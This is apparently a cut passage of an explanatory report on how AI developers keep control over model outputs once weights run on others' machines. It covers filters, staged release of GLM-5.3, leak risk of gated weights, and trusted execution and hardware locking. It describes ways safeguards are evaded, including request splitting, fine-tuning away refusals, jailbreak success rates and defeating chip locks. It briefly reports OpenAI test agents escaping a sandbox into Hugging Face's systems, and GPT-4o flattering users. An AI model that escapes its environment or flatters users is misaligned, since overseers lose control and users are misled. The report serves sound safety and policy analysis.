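# Controlling deployed model outputs when the developer does not control the infrastructure

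## What does a developer lose when the model runs on someone else's machines?

The organisation that trained an AI model, its developer, can let other people use it in two ways. It can run the model as an online service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude, or it can give a copy to another party, the operator, which then runs the model's hardware and software.

A copy of a model is mostly a file of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and then uses to turn a request into an answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion weights for the larger model, and the file would fit on a memory stick. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its training data and code are not public. A closed model's weights are unpublished, although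 the developer may place a copy with a cloud company or a customer.

A developer that runs its own service has several chances to stop a harmful answer, and most of them depend on owning or renting the machines.

### One request through a developer-run service

In May 2026, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on how well a mosquito-borne virus spreads and how it evades immunity. A military research institute was to host the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what followed, and the case involves nearly every step of a hosted service.

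The service first checks the account, including who signed up, who pays and where the connection comes from. In this case that check had already failed. The request came through a platform for dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform tunnelled its traffic through American servers, and its builders used invented identities and grey-market resellers to get their own accounts.

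An input filter comes next. It is often a classifier, a separate model that only sorts text into categories such as permitted and forbidden biology. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the request.

If the request had got through, it would have reached a model with refusal training. Developers usually start with a model trained on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company shows the model ideal responses, then has it write its own, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Refusal training applies the same method with examples and scores that favour declining certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly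 malicious requests from an Iranian malware author, but the safeguards did worse when he split the job into small pieces across later sessions.

An output filter then checks the answer, in case a cleverly worded prompt has got past the refusals. The service also keeps a log, so an investigator can connect many requests that rarely reveal much on their own. Anthropic's investigators started from one blocked grant application and found the whole platform. Even a hosted service can lack logs, because some customers have agreements under which nobody retains their data. The platform had used such a channel to hide what its researchers were asking.

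Finally, the developer loses the ability to ban users and update its safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network. The people behind the platform were back within days and changed their software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Such bans are routine. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned from them to update its classifiers.

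So hosted control leaks. But Anthropic could see the leaks and respond to them, and the people on the other side could do little except send text. They could not tamper with the model, that is, change its weights or internal workings. (There is a partial exception. Some developers sell fine-tuning as an online service, and researchers have tampered with models that way, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out.)

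### Five other places to run the same model

A developer can place its model with a cloud company that sells access to it. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that its own staff run. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it sees neither the logs nor customers' prompts and answers. AWS does the monitoring instead. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping all traffic for up to 30 days, with some customers exempt until the end of 2026. AWS staff may review whatever a classifier flags, and AWS can suspend a customer.

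The developer has to negotiate how much it sees. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would hold them for 30 days and could have people read them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported strong objections from customers who had picked Bedrock because model developers never saw their data. AWS's *Data retention* now lists that arrangement as a legacy mode. In its place, some developers require AWS to do the human review itself as a condition of offering the model, which keeps the safeguard but means the developer no longer sees for itself what the review finds.

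The developer loses more when the model runs in a customer's closed network. A bank or a ministry runs the copy on its own machines, perhaps with no internet connection. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involves this kind of setting. The developer has a contract with a known customer, but it learns about individual requests only if the customer reports them, and a patch takes effect only when the customer installs it.

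When a developer ships a model inside an app or operating system for phones or laptops, many strangers get a copy of the weights, and the model's answers never need to leave the device. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle for small models. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, for example, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. The developer keeps some control through software updates, but only as long as the device connects and its owner accepts them.

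A developer has no customer relationship with people who download an open-weight model. Anyone can copy the file, run it, alter it and pass it on. The same is largely true of a closed model whose weights leak. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats the two cases together because the developer cannot shut down what others build in either case.

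The last setting is a derivative, a modified copy of a released model. Someone fine-tunes the original, or merges it with another model, and publishes the result. Others may then modify it again, often in other countries. Casper and colleagues note that these long chains of modification make it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. A derivative may have lost its refusals several modifications before the current operator downloaded it.

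The entries below show what usually remains of each step for the developer. Contracts and product design can change the entries for closed networks and devices.

| Step | Third-party cloud | Customer's closed network | Phone or laptop | Open-weight download | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Cloud company does it | Developer vets the customer, customer vets its users | Only if the app requires sign-in | None | None |
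| Input and output filters | Yes, on the cloud company's machines | If the customer leaves them on | If the owner leaves them on | Only if the operator adds them | Only if the operator adds them |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes, unless the customer alters the weights | Yes, unless the owner alters the weights | Yes, until someone alters the weights | Often weak or gone |
| Log | Cloud company holds it | Customer holds it | On the device, if anywhere | Operator's choice | Operator's choice |
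| Ban | Through the cloud company | Developer can end the contract, but the copy may still run | Only for features that need sign-in | None | None |
| Patch or withdrawal | Through the cloud company | When the customer acts | With a software update | New version only, old copies remain | Only if the derivative's maker adopts it |

Refusal training is the only safeguard that stays with the model file wherever it runs, which is why so many researchers are trying to make it harder to remove.

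### Rollback and recall

A developer that cannot patch or withdraw a deployed model cannot correct the model's mistakes (bottom row of the table).

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, although a few expert testers felt something was slightly off. After two days of watching real use, the company could see the problem. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

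Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in August of the same year. They put the larger version at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work. OpenAI said in the model card that, after release, attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and the company would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. It could publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that such a fix works only where operators adopt it. They also note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

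The fault in GPT-4o came from ordinary training, not an attack, and ordinary tests did not catch it. OpenAI found it by watching how people used the model, and could fix it because it controlled the servers. If people had been running downloaded copies instead, OpenAI could not have found the fault this way or fixed it in those copies. This is a large part of the case for staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps before publishing any weights.

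### What users gain

There are good reasons to run a model oneself, and most of them come from the same facts that cost the developer its control.

Privacy is the clearest reason for customers to run a model on their own machines. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't send patient data to anyone. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock with a data-sharing condition, one German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the condition "a deal breaker for us", and others asked how they could lawfully use the model with health records. A local copy also works without a reliable internet connection.

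Some research on why models behave as they do requires direct access to the weights, and outside auditors can test a downloaded model with the same tools an attacker would use. Operators can also adapt the model, for instance to a language or profession that the developer had no commercial reason to serve. Tse and colleagues list all of these among the benefits of open weights. Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops large models, helped produce their framework, which still discusses the risks openly.

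The last gain is independence from the provider. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025) that local hosting guarantees access to the same version of a model for as long as the operator wants it. A provider can withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and it complied by disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The ability to shut off a model for everyone should reassure people worried about dangerous models, but it also gave businesses that had built on Fable 5 a reason to want their own copy.

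Small models need only a decent laptop, but large ones are expensive to self-host. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, even in compressed form, would take at least $200,000 in graphics processors.

### The controls that remain, and the people they work on

When a model runs on someone else's machines, the developer loses physical control, which is the power to switch off a server or refuse it a connection. The developer then has to rely on informational control, which works through who gets the weights, what information the model contains, what it outputs, what is recorded, and how outputs are marked.

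Informational control can act in five places. The developer can control access by deciding who receives the weights and when. It can shape the weights themselves through refusal training or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Filters, monitors and logs sit around the model, and an operator can install or remove them. The developer can also try to watermark the outputs with a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise a text or picture after it has left the operator's machine. Finally, law, including licences and contracts, affects the operator's incentives but does not change the software.

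How much any of these safeguards helps depends on the operator, and it helps to distinguish three kinds. A cooperative operator wants the safeguards to work. For example, a company that builds a tutoring service on gpt-oss doesn't want it to produce abuse, so it will follow OpenAI's advice and add the filters that the model lacks on its own.

A careless operator causes problems without meaning harm. It may skip the filters, never install an update, or fine-tune the model on harmless, commonly used data and weaken its refusals without noticing. Tse and colleagues class this last effect as an accident risk. Good defaults, clear instructions, and safeguards that survive some mishandling all help a lot here.

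A hostile operator wants the outputs that the safeguards exist to prevent. A filter runs on the operator's own computer, so a hostile operator can choose not to run it. Refusal training takes more effort to remove, but the operator can try as often as it likes, because the developer can't log the failed attempts or close the operator's account. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can at best make this laborious. A filter that stops nearly every bad request in a cooperative company's product may therefore stop none from a hostile operator, so test results from that product are almost no use for predicting how well the filter will work against a hostile operator.

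In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which ran on the agency's own premises with a local model.

Hostile operators are presumably a small minority, but once one of them strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone else can download it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Tse and colleagues expect this to be somewhat harder with the very largest models, because fine-tuning and serving them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Those requirements protect against a lone amateur who starts from the original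 weights, but much less so once a better-equipped group has published an altered version, because the amateur then needs only enough hardware to run it and can rent that by the hour.

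## Can a developer limit who gets the weights, and when?

A developer keeps every control that a hosted service offers until a copy of the weights leaves its servers. It can give up those controls gradually by widening access in steps, and the most important step is the first one that gives someone else a copy.

### Between a hosted service and a public download

At the closed end, the developer runs the model and users send it requests, but the developer can still treat some users differently. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

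A developer can also let vetted researchers do more than send text to the model. Tse and colleagues argue that people who audit a model before its weights go public need full access to those weights, because attackers will have the same access after release. Researchers can try fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering on the developer's machines, without taking a copy of the weights.

With a gated download, approved applicants get their own copy of the weights. On Hugging Face, an applicant logs in, accepts the conditions and waits for a decision. A demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, uses this feature, and a person reviews each request. The page copies the application form that the Chinese developer Z.ai used for its security partners.

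A staged release moves through some of these options in order.

| Option | What the developer can observe | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Accounts, requests and answers | Everything: it can ban users, patch the model or withdraw it |
| Vetted researchers on the developer's machines | The same, plus what happens when experts tamper with the model | Everything: it can end the access at any time |
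| Gated download | Who applied and who received a copy | Future downloads only |
| Public download | Download counts and whatever derivatives people publish | Future downloads from its own page only |
| Staged release | Whatever the current stage allows | Everything, until the first copy leaves |

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai went through most of these stages in two weeks in August 2026. On the 14th it announced GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model especially good at programming. Z.ai built it from the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. All of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. In the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

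The company supported this with results from three tests. CyberGym asks a model to trigger known bugs in real software, and GLM-5.3 succeeded on 84.5% of 1,507 tasks, slightly ahead of the best American models. The other two tests measure the harder task of turning a bug into a working attack. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 bugs in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. On ExploitGym, it completed 105 of 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, up from 29. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and completed 181 ExploitGym tasks, so GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models at turning bugs into working attacks.

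Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. By 18 August other customers could use the model through Z.ai's hosted service, but the company reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also screened risky requests, monitored the model's activity and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It opened a public register of the security flaws its GLM models had found and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

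Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, a day after releasing a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Most accounts agree on the 28th, but the Italian IT company noze dates the files to 25 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Li Zixuan, speaking for the company, said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber capability.

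The files then spread quickly. noze's follow-up article, *GLM-5.3*, counted 94,403 downloads of the large model and 441,348 of Flash by 2 September. Other groups had already made compressed copies. These matter because the full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, while the smallest compressed version needs 217, according to calculations by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. He thought a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a mid-sized compressed version. Z.ai had acknowledged on launch day that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

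### What the two weeks could and could not buy

The delay gave Z.ai time to test, but outsiders can't easily tell how well it used that time, because the model card has pages of benchmark scores and no results from the safety evaluation. Cornelißen concluded the day after publication that nobody outside the company could judge what the delay had achieved. He thought the main news was that a company known for fast releases had postponed one over cyber risk at all.

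Much of the safeguard work also stayed on Z.ai's servers, since only one of the measures CNA listed, the training to reject malicious tasks, travels with the weights. That training doesn't seem to have been strong. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a month later, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The security firm Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

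A delay can also help people who maintain vulnerable software. A developer whose model can find flaws can use it to find them first, report them privately and give the maintainers time to publish patches. Z.ai counted more than 2,400 findings on launch day, so most of the searching came before the delay. Four days later, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) listed 2,436 findings from the register, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo, meaning that their details stay secret, usually while maintainers prepare a fix. Partners had done much of this work. The firm Clouditera Security had submitted 56% of the findings, and two university laboratories had submitted over 500 more.

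Two weeks is very little time for patching, though. Anthropic has run a similar programme for longer and publishes a running count of reported vulnerabilities and known patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches for them. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026), an increase of 532 patches in 164 days, or about 45 every two weeks.

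If the maintainers who heard from Z.ai's partners worked at the same pace, they patched about 2% of the embargoed flaws during the delay. This estimate is rough because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, and maintainers may have fixed some of Z.ai's findings before 14 August. But even if the true figure is five times higher, maintainers patched only about 10% of the flaws during the delay. Users then need more time to install each patch, and no delay helps with flaws that nobody has found yet.

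Anthropic held back its own model for much longer. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, because it was Anthropic's first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Fasano and colleagues credit the defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic could not control when another developer would catch up. The defenders' head start lasted less than five months, because GLM-5.3 could do much the same kind of work and anyone could download it.

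### Why gated downloads leak

A developer can limit downloads to approved researchers, but the weights can still leak to the public. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and won approval. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but people had already passed the files on, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

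A simple calculation shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose a developer gives copies to 500 approved recipients, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, whether through malice, carelessness or a break-in. Each recipient then keeps it safe with a probability of 0.995. If the recipients are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92.

One leak is enough to make the weights public. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak falls to 22%. To get it down to 10% with all 500, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 4,700, which would be hard to achieve on a university computer network.

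The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the assumption that copies leak independently is doubtful. Several recipients may keep their copies with the same cloud company or run the same faulty server software, so one break-in could expose many copies. Suppose the 500 copies sit in 50 groups of ten, and each group has a 0.5% chance of leaking all ten copies together. The chance of any leak is then 22%, compared with 92% if each copy leaks independently.

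Uncertainty about the recipients has a similar effect. A developer might think its recipients are equally likely to be all careful, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking, or all careless, each with a 0.9% chance. The average chance per recipient is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one leak drops to about 69%.

Assuming that leaks are independent therefore exaggerates the danger if the 0.5% already includes shared causes, such as a break-in at a cloud company. If it covers only each recipient's own mistakes, shared causes add to the risk and the real figure is above 92%. If the 0.5% is a chance per year and leaks are independent, the first leak happens after about five months on average, and the chance of at least one leak exceeds 99% after two years.

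The best way to limit leaks is probably to hand out fewer copies of the weights. A security partner who tests the model on the developer's servers has no file to leak, so that arrangement is better whenever it gives the partner enough access. Developers are also working on encrypted and split models, which would make a stolen copy less useful.

### The dispute over publishing weights

In 2026, whether developers should publish powerful weights at all became a political dispute. US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In July, companies and organisations responded with a letter defending open weights, which gathered more than 230 signatures. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported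 mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing system Drupal and firmly supports open weights, recounts this exchange in *Responsibility follows control*. He argues that the two sides agree that open weights can create risks and disagree mostly about when those risks justify stopping a release. He would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that publishing would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking would substantially reduce that danger, not just move the release to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophe much easier, but he thought one would eventually appear.

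The first condition is a version of the marginal-risk argument, which holds that one should judge a release by the danger it adds to what people can already get. The result depends heavily on which models the release is compared with. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below the best closed models. But Kimi K3, previously the leading open-weight model overall, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's table, so GLM-5.3 was a large improvement for anyone who wanted to run their own model.

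Cornelißen argues that the release of GLM-5.3 should be judged against closed models. Anyone who can assemble the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so he thinks the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. He adds that no provider can lock users out of a model they host themselves. That protection from being locked out is a large part of the appeal for a hostile operator, so a comparison with earlier open-weight models better shows what hostile operators gained.

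Defenders gain from the same freedom. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's test agents escaped from an ExploitGym environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the leading American models had refused to help. Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers.

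OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the other view, warning three days after the launch that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat. The evidence is a joint test by the American and British government AI institutes in July, in which Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But GLM-5.3, the later model, was much better at this than Kimi K3, so the test is not very reassuring about it.

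Buytaert's second condition is harder to meet. An American rule can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights, and a ban on American companies using them would mostly affect cooperative operators. If GLM-5.3 had been withheld, anyone could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, the model it was built on. Another group would have needed Z.ai's training methods and a good deal of computing power to get the same improvement, so a block might have delayed it by some months. At the pace of Anthropic's programme, five months allows time for around 500 patches, which is useful but far too few to clear the list.

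Tse and colleagues warn that judging releases one at a time can miss small increases in risk that add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. Each new model becomes part of what people can already get, which makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. They recommend that developers also periodically check the cumulative increase in risk.

Their framework, which Z.ai wrote jointly with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones:

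- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that someone has fine-tuned for harm.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer can use a staged release, vetted researchers or gated access, or can host the model while it decides about the weights.
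- **Red:** the model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm, for instance in biology or cyber offence, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

The boundaries depend on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can absorb the damage. For open weights, Tse and colleagues would set the boundaries at a lower level of capability and judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after fine-tuning.

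Many yellow-zone measures stop working once the weights are public, so a model that needs them should stay unpublished until something changes. Tests might show that even a version without refusals is acceptably safe, or society might become better protected, for example because maintainers have patched enough software. Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 like a yellow model until 28 August and like a green one afterwards. The framework presents this as a practical example of staged release, with the weights published after the safety evaluations were complete. Outsiders would need the results of those evaluations, above all for versions with the refusals removed, to check whether the model belonged in the green zone.

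If later evidence puts a published model in the red zone, Tse and colleagues leave the response to everyone else who handles the model or is exposed to it, such as the platforms that host its derivatives and the maintainers of the software it can attack.

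## Can weights be locked so that they run only on approved terms?

Anyone who has an ordinary copy of a model's weights can run it. Researchers and companies have worked on four designs that would let a developer hand over a copy and still set conditions on its use. The most advanced encrypts the weights so that only a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, can decrypt them. Hardware locking alters the weights so that they work properly only on certain chips. In split inference, the developer gives the operator part of the model and keeps the rest on its own servers. Homomorphic encryption lets the operator run the model while its weights stay encrypted.

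| Design | What the operator can see | What the operator can change | How the developer revokes access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Prompts and answers, but not the weights | Nothing inside the approved software | It disables the key, which takes effect at the next start | Recent chips and approval of every update |
| Hardware locking | Everything, once an approved chip has loaded the model | Everything, on an approved chip | It can't | Locks that fail when hardware or drivers change |
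| Split inference | Its own layers, and what goes into and out of the hidden ones | Its own layers | It stops answering, with immediate effect | A delay for every word |
| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts, answers and encrypted weights | The calculation, but only by spoiling the result | It stops encrypting new prompts | Far too much computing for a large model |

### A key that only approved software receives

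A trusted execution environment is designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt any data that leaves the processor. An administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only encrypted data.

Large models run on graphics chips, which for a long time had no isolated area for running a model. An early system called Slalom disguised the user's data before sending it to a graphics chip, but left the weights on the chip unprotected. MLCapsule, published in 2021, ran a provider's model in an isolated area of the user's own device, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). Running large language models in isolation became practical when NVIDIA added protected modes to its graphics chips,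 according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a developer can use this on a customer's machines:

1. The developer packs all the software that will run the model into one image and signs it. It also encrypts the weights and writes a policy that states when a key service may release the key.
2. The operator starts the image on its own hardware, in protected mode.
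3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The chips reply with a signed report on the hardware, the firmware and the image. The report includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one. This exchange is remote attestation.
4. The verifier compares the report with the values the developer has approved. It rejects unexpected firmware, altered software and disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the protected area over a secure channel.
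6. The software decrypts the weights there and starts to accept requests.

NVIDIA designed this to protect the weights, but the same check could protect an output filter. The developer could build a filter into the image and make every answer pass through it before leaving the protected area. The chips' report covers the whole image, so if the operator deletes the filter, the report no longer matches and the operator doesn't get the key, leaving it with only an encrypted file. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the key to be withheld for any unapproved image, and even for a changed launch setting. The operator also couldn't fine-tune the refusals away, because it can't read or alter the weights.

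If the hardware is secure, this would prevent a hostile operator from switching off the filter. The operator could still search for prompts that get past it, and nobody outside would notice, because in NVIDIA's design the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. A developer could program the image to shut down after too many blocked requests, if its customers would accept that.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the hardware does not protect customers against a malicious image from the model's developer, and suggests source review or an outside audit where the stakes are high. The operator can still make the model unavailable by switching off the machine, blocking its network connection or refusing to start the model.

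A developer can revoke access to a model by disabling its key, but a model that is already running usually keeps running until someone restarts it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that attestation usually happens once, at startup. In one version of NVIDIA's design, the developer loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. This suits a site without an internet connection, but a developer that can't reach the key service would need the customer's help to withdraw a key. The developer could cut off access faster by writing the image so that the model stops unless a fresh approval arrives every day. The customer would then depend on the developer daily, which is part of what it wanted to avoid by hosting the model itself.

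The protection slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, with the protection on and off. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the protected model produced between 1.0% and 7.5% less text per second, with an average loss of just under 4%. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is a little high, since only two of the 14 combinations reached it. For NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, *From Models to Services* puts the overhead below 7% for most requests.

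The operational burden is probably the larger drawback. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, any update that changes a component covered by the chips' report stops the release of keys until someone has reviewed and registered the new version. If an operator installs a routine firmware patch before then, its model may not start.

### What companies have shipped

Google launched Gemini for customers' own data centres in August 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the release included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and supported confidential computing, the industry's name for this kind of protection, on both ordinary processors and graphics chips. In one version of the product, Gemini runs inside protected virtual machines on the customer's hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. This version runs only on configurations that Google has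 certified, and Google Cloud sets up the remote attestation of the machines that host the models. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists protecting the weights during use as one purpose of this setup.

The 2025 release also had built-in tools for detecting harmful content. SiliconANGLE described them as helping customers with their own compliance, so they aren't evidence that Google forces a filter on customers who don't want one. The hardware would still allow a compulsory filter like the one described above.

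Newer models have reached customers only as previews. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers, and said that SpaceXAI planned to bring its latest models to Dell's systems with the same protection. Smaller developers use the approach too. The security company Fortanix quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as saying that the approach lets government, healthcare and finance organisations run ElevenLabs' models on their own servers.

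Phones and laptops are harder to secure, because the developer has no contract with most of their owners. A phone's operating system normally keeps each app out of other apps' files, so one app can't easily copy another's model. This offers much less protection against an owner who has removed the phone's restrictions.

*AttestLLM* (2025) proposes a stronger check, in which a device looks for a hidden mark in a model's weights, verifies it inside a trusted execution environment, and blocks any model that fails. This could stop someone from swapping in a tampered model, but it does less to stop someone from running an approved model on another device. The model itself runs outside the trusted environment, where resellers and others in the supply chain often have access. Someone who copied the weights from there could run them on a computer that doesn't make the check.

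### Using the chip itself as a lock

Hardware locking doesn't need a key service or an internet connection. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) tested two kinds of lock on small models.

A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Chips differ in which shortcuts they support. Some run faster when many of a model's weights are zero, for instance, and some handle number formats that others don't. Clifford and colleagues fine-tuned models to work in one form and fail in another, by minimising

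error in the approved form + λ × (ε − error in the other form)².

Here ε is a deliberately high error, and λ sets how much the second part counts towards the total. As training lowers the total, the model stays accurate in the approved form, while its error in the other form moves towards ε. One image classifier kept its 93% accuracy in the approved form, but setting a quarter of its weights to zero cut its accuracy to about 10%, the same as random guessing.

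Soft locks are easy to get around. In some tests, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy after about five passes through the data, and in others, adding a little random noise to the weights restored much of it. An attacker who can tolerate a slower model can also leave the weights alone and imitate the approved chip in software. With a language model of 2.7 billion weights, this roughly halved the speed, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word).

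A hard lock turns some physical trait of the chip into an encryption key. One version counts how many clock cycles a graphics chip takes to add numbers repeatedly, which gives a key of at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities. Clifford and colleagues measured how long it takes to try every key on their small test model. With their best method the time was 1.3 × 2^b seconds for a key of b bits, so 20 bits would take

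1.3 × 2^20 ≈ 1.4 million seconds,

or about 16 days of work for one processor, and less than a day for 20 of them. Each guess costs more with a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to see whether the guess was right. But the attacker may not need to guess. Two different NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, produced the same number, so anyone with either card could unlock a model meant for the other.

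A better source of keys is the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a chip's memory when the chip powers on. The pattern differs between individual chips and provides more than 256 bits, too many to guess. It isn't perfectly stable, and the researchers estimate an error rate of 5%. Driver updates and ageing chips could also lock out legitimate users.

Clifford and colleagues don't consider attackers with physical access to the approved hardware, and they write that none of their mechanisms is secure on its own. Hardware locking therefore helps against a thief who copies the file to other hardware, but it does almost nothing against the approved operator. Once the chip has unlocked the weights, they are in ordinary memory, where the operator can copy them, fine-tune them and run them without a filter. The developer can't revoke access either, because the chip generates its own key and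 never has to request one.

Combining the lock with a trusted execution environment would help with some of this. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes using such an environment to bind licensed weights to a single device, but this is still a proposal. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could at best help in niche applications, because it needs specialised, secure hardware that less wealthy developers may be unable to afford.

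### Keeping some layers at home

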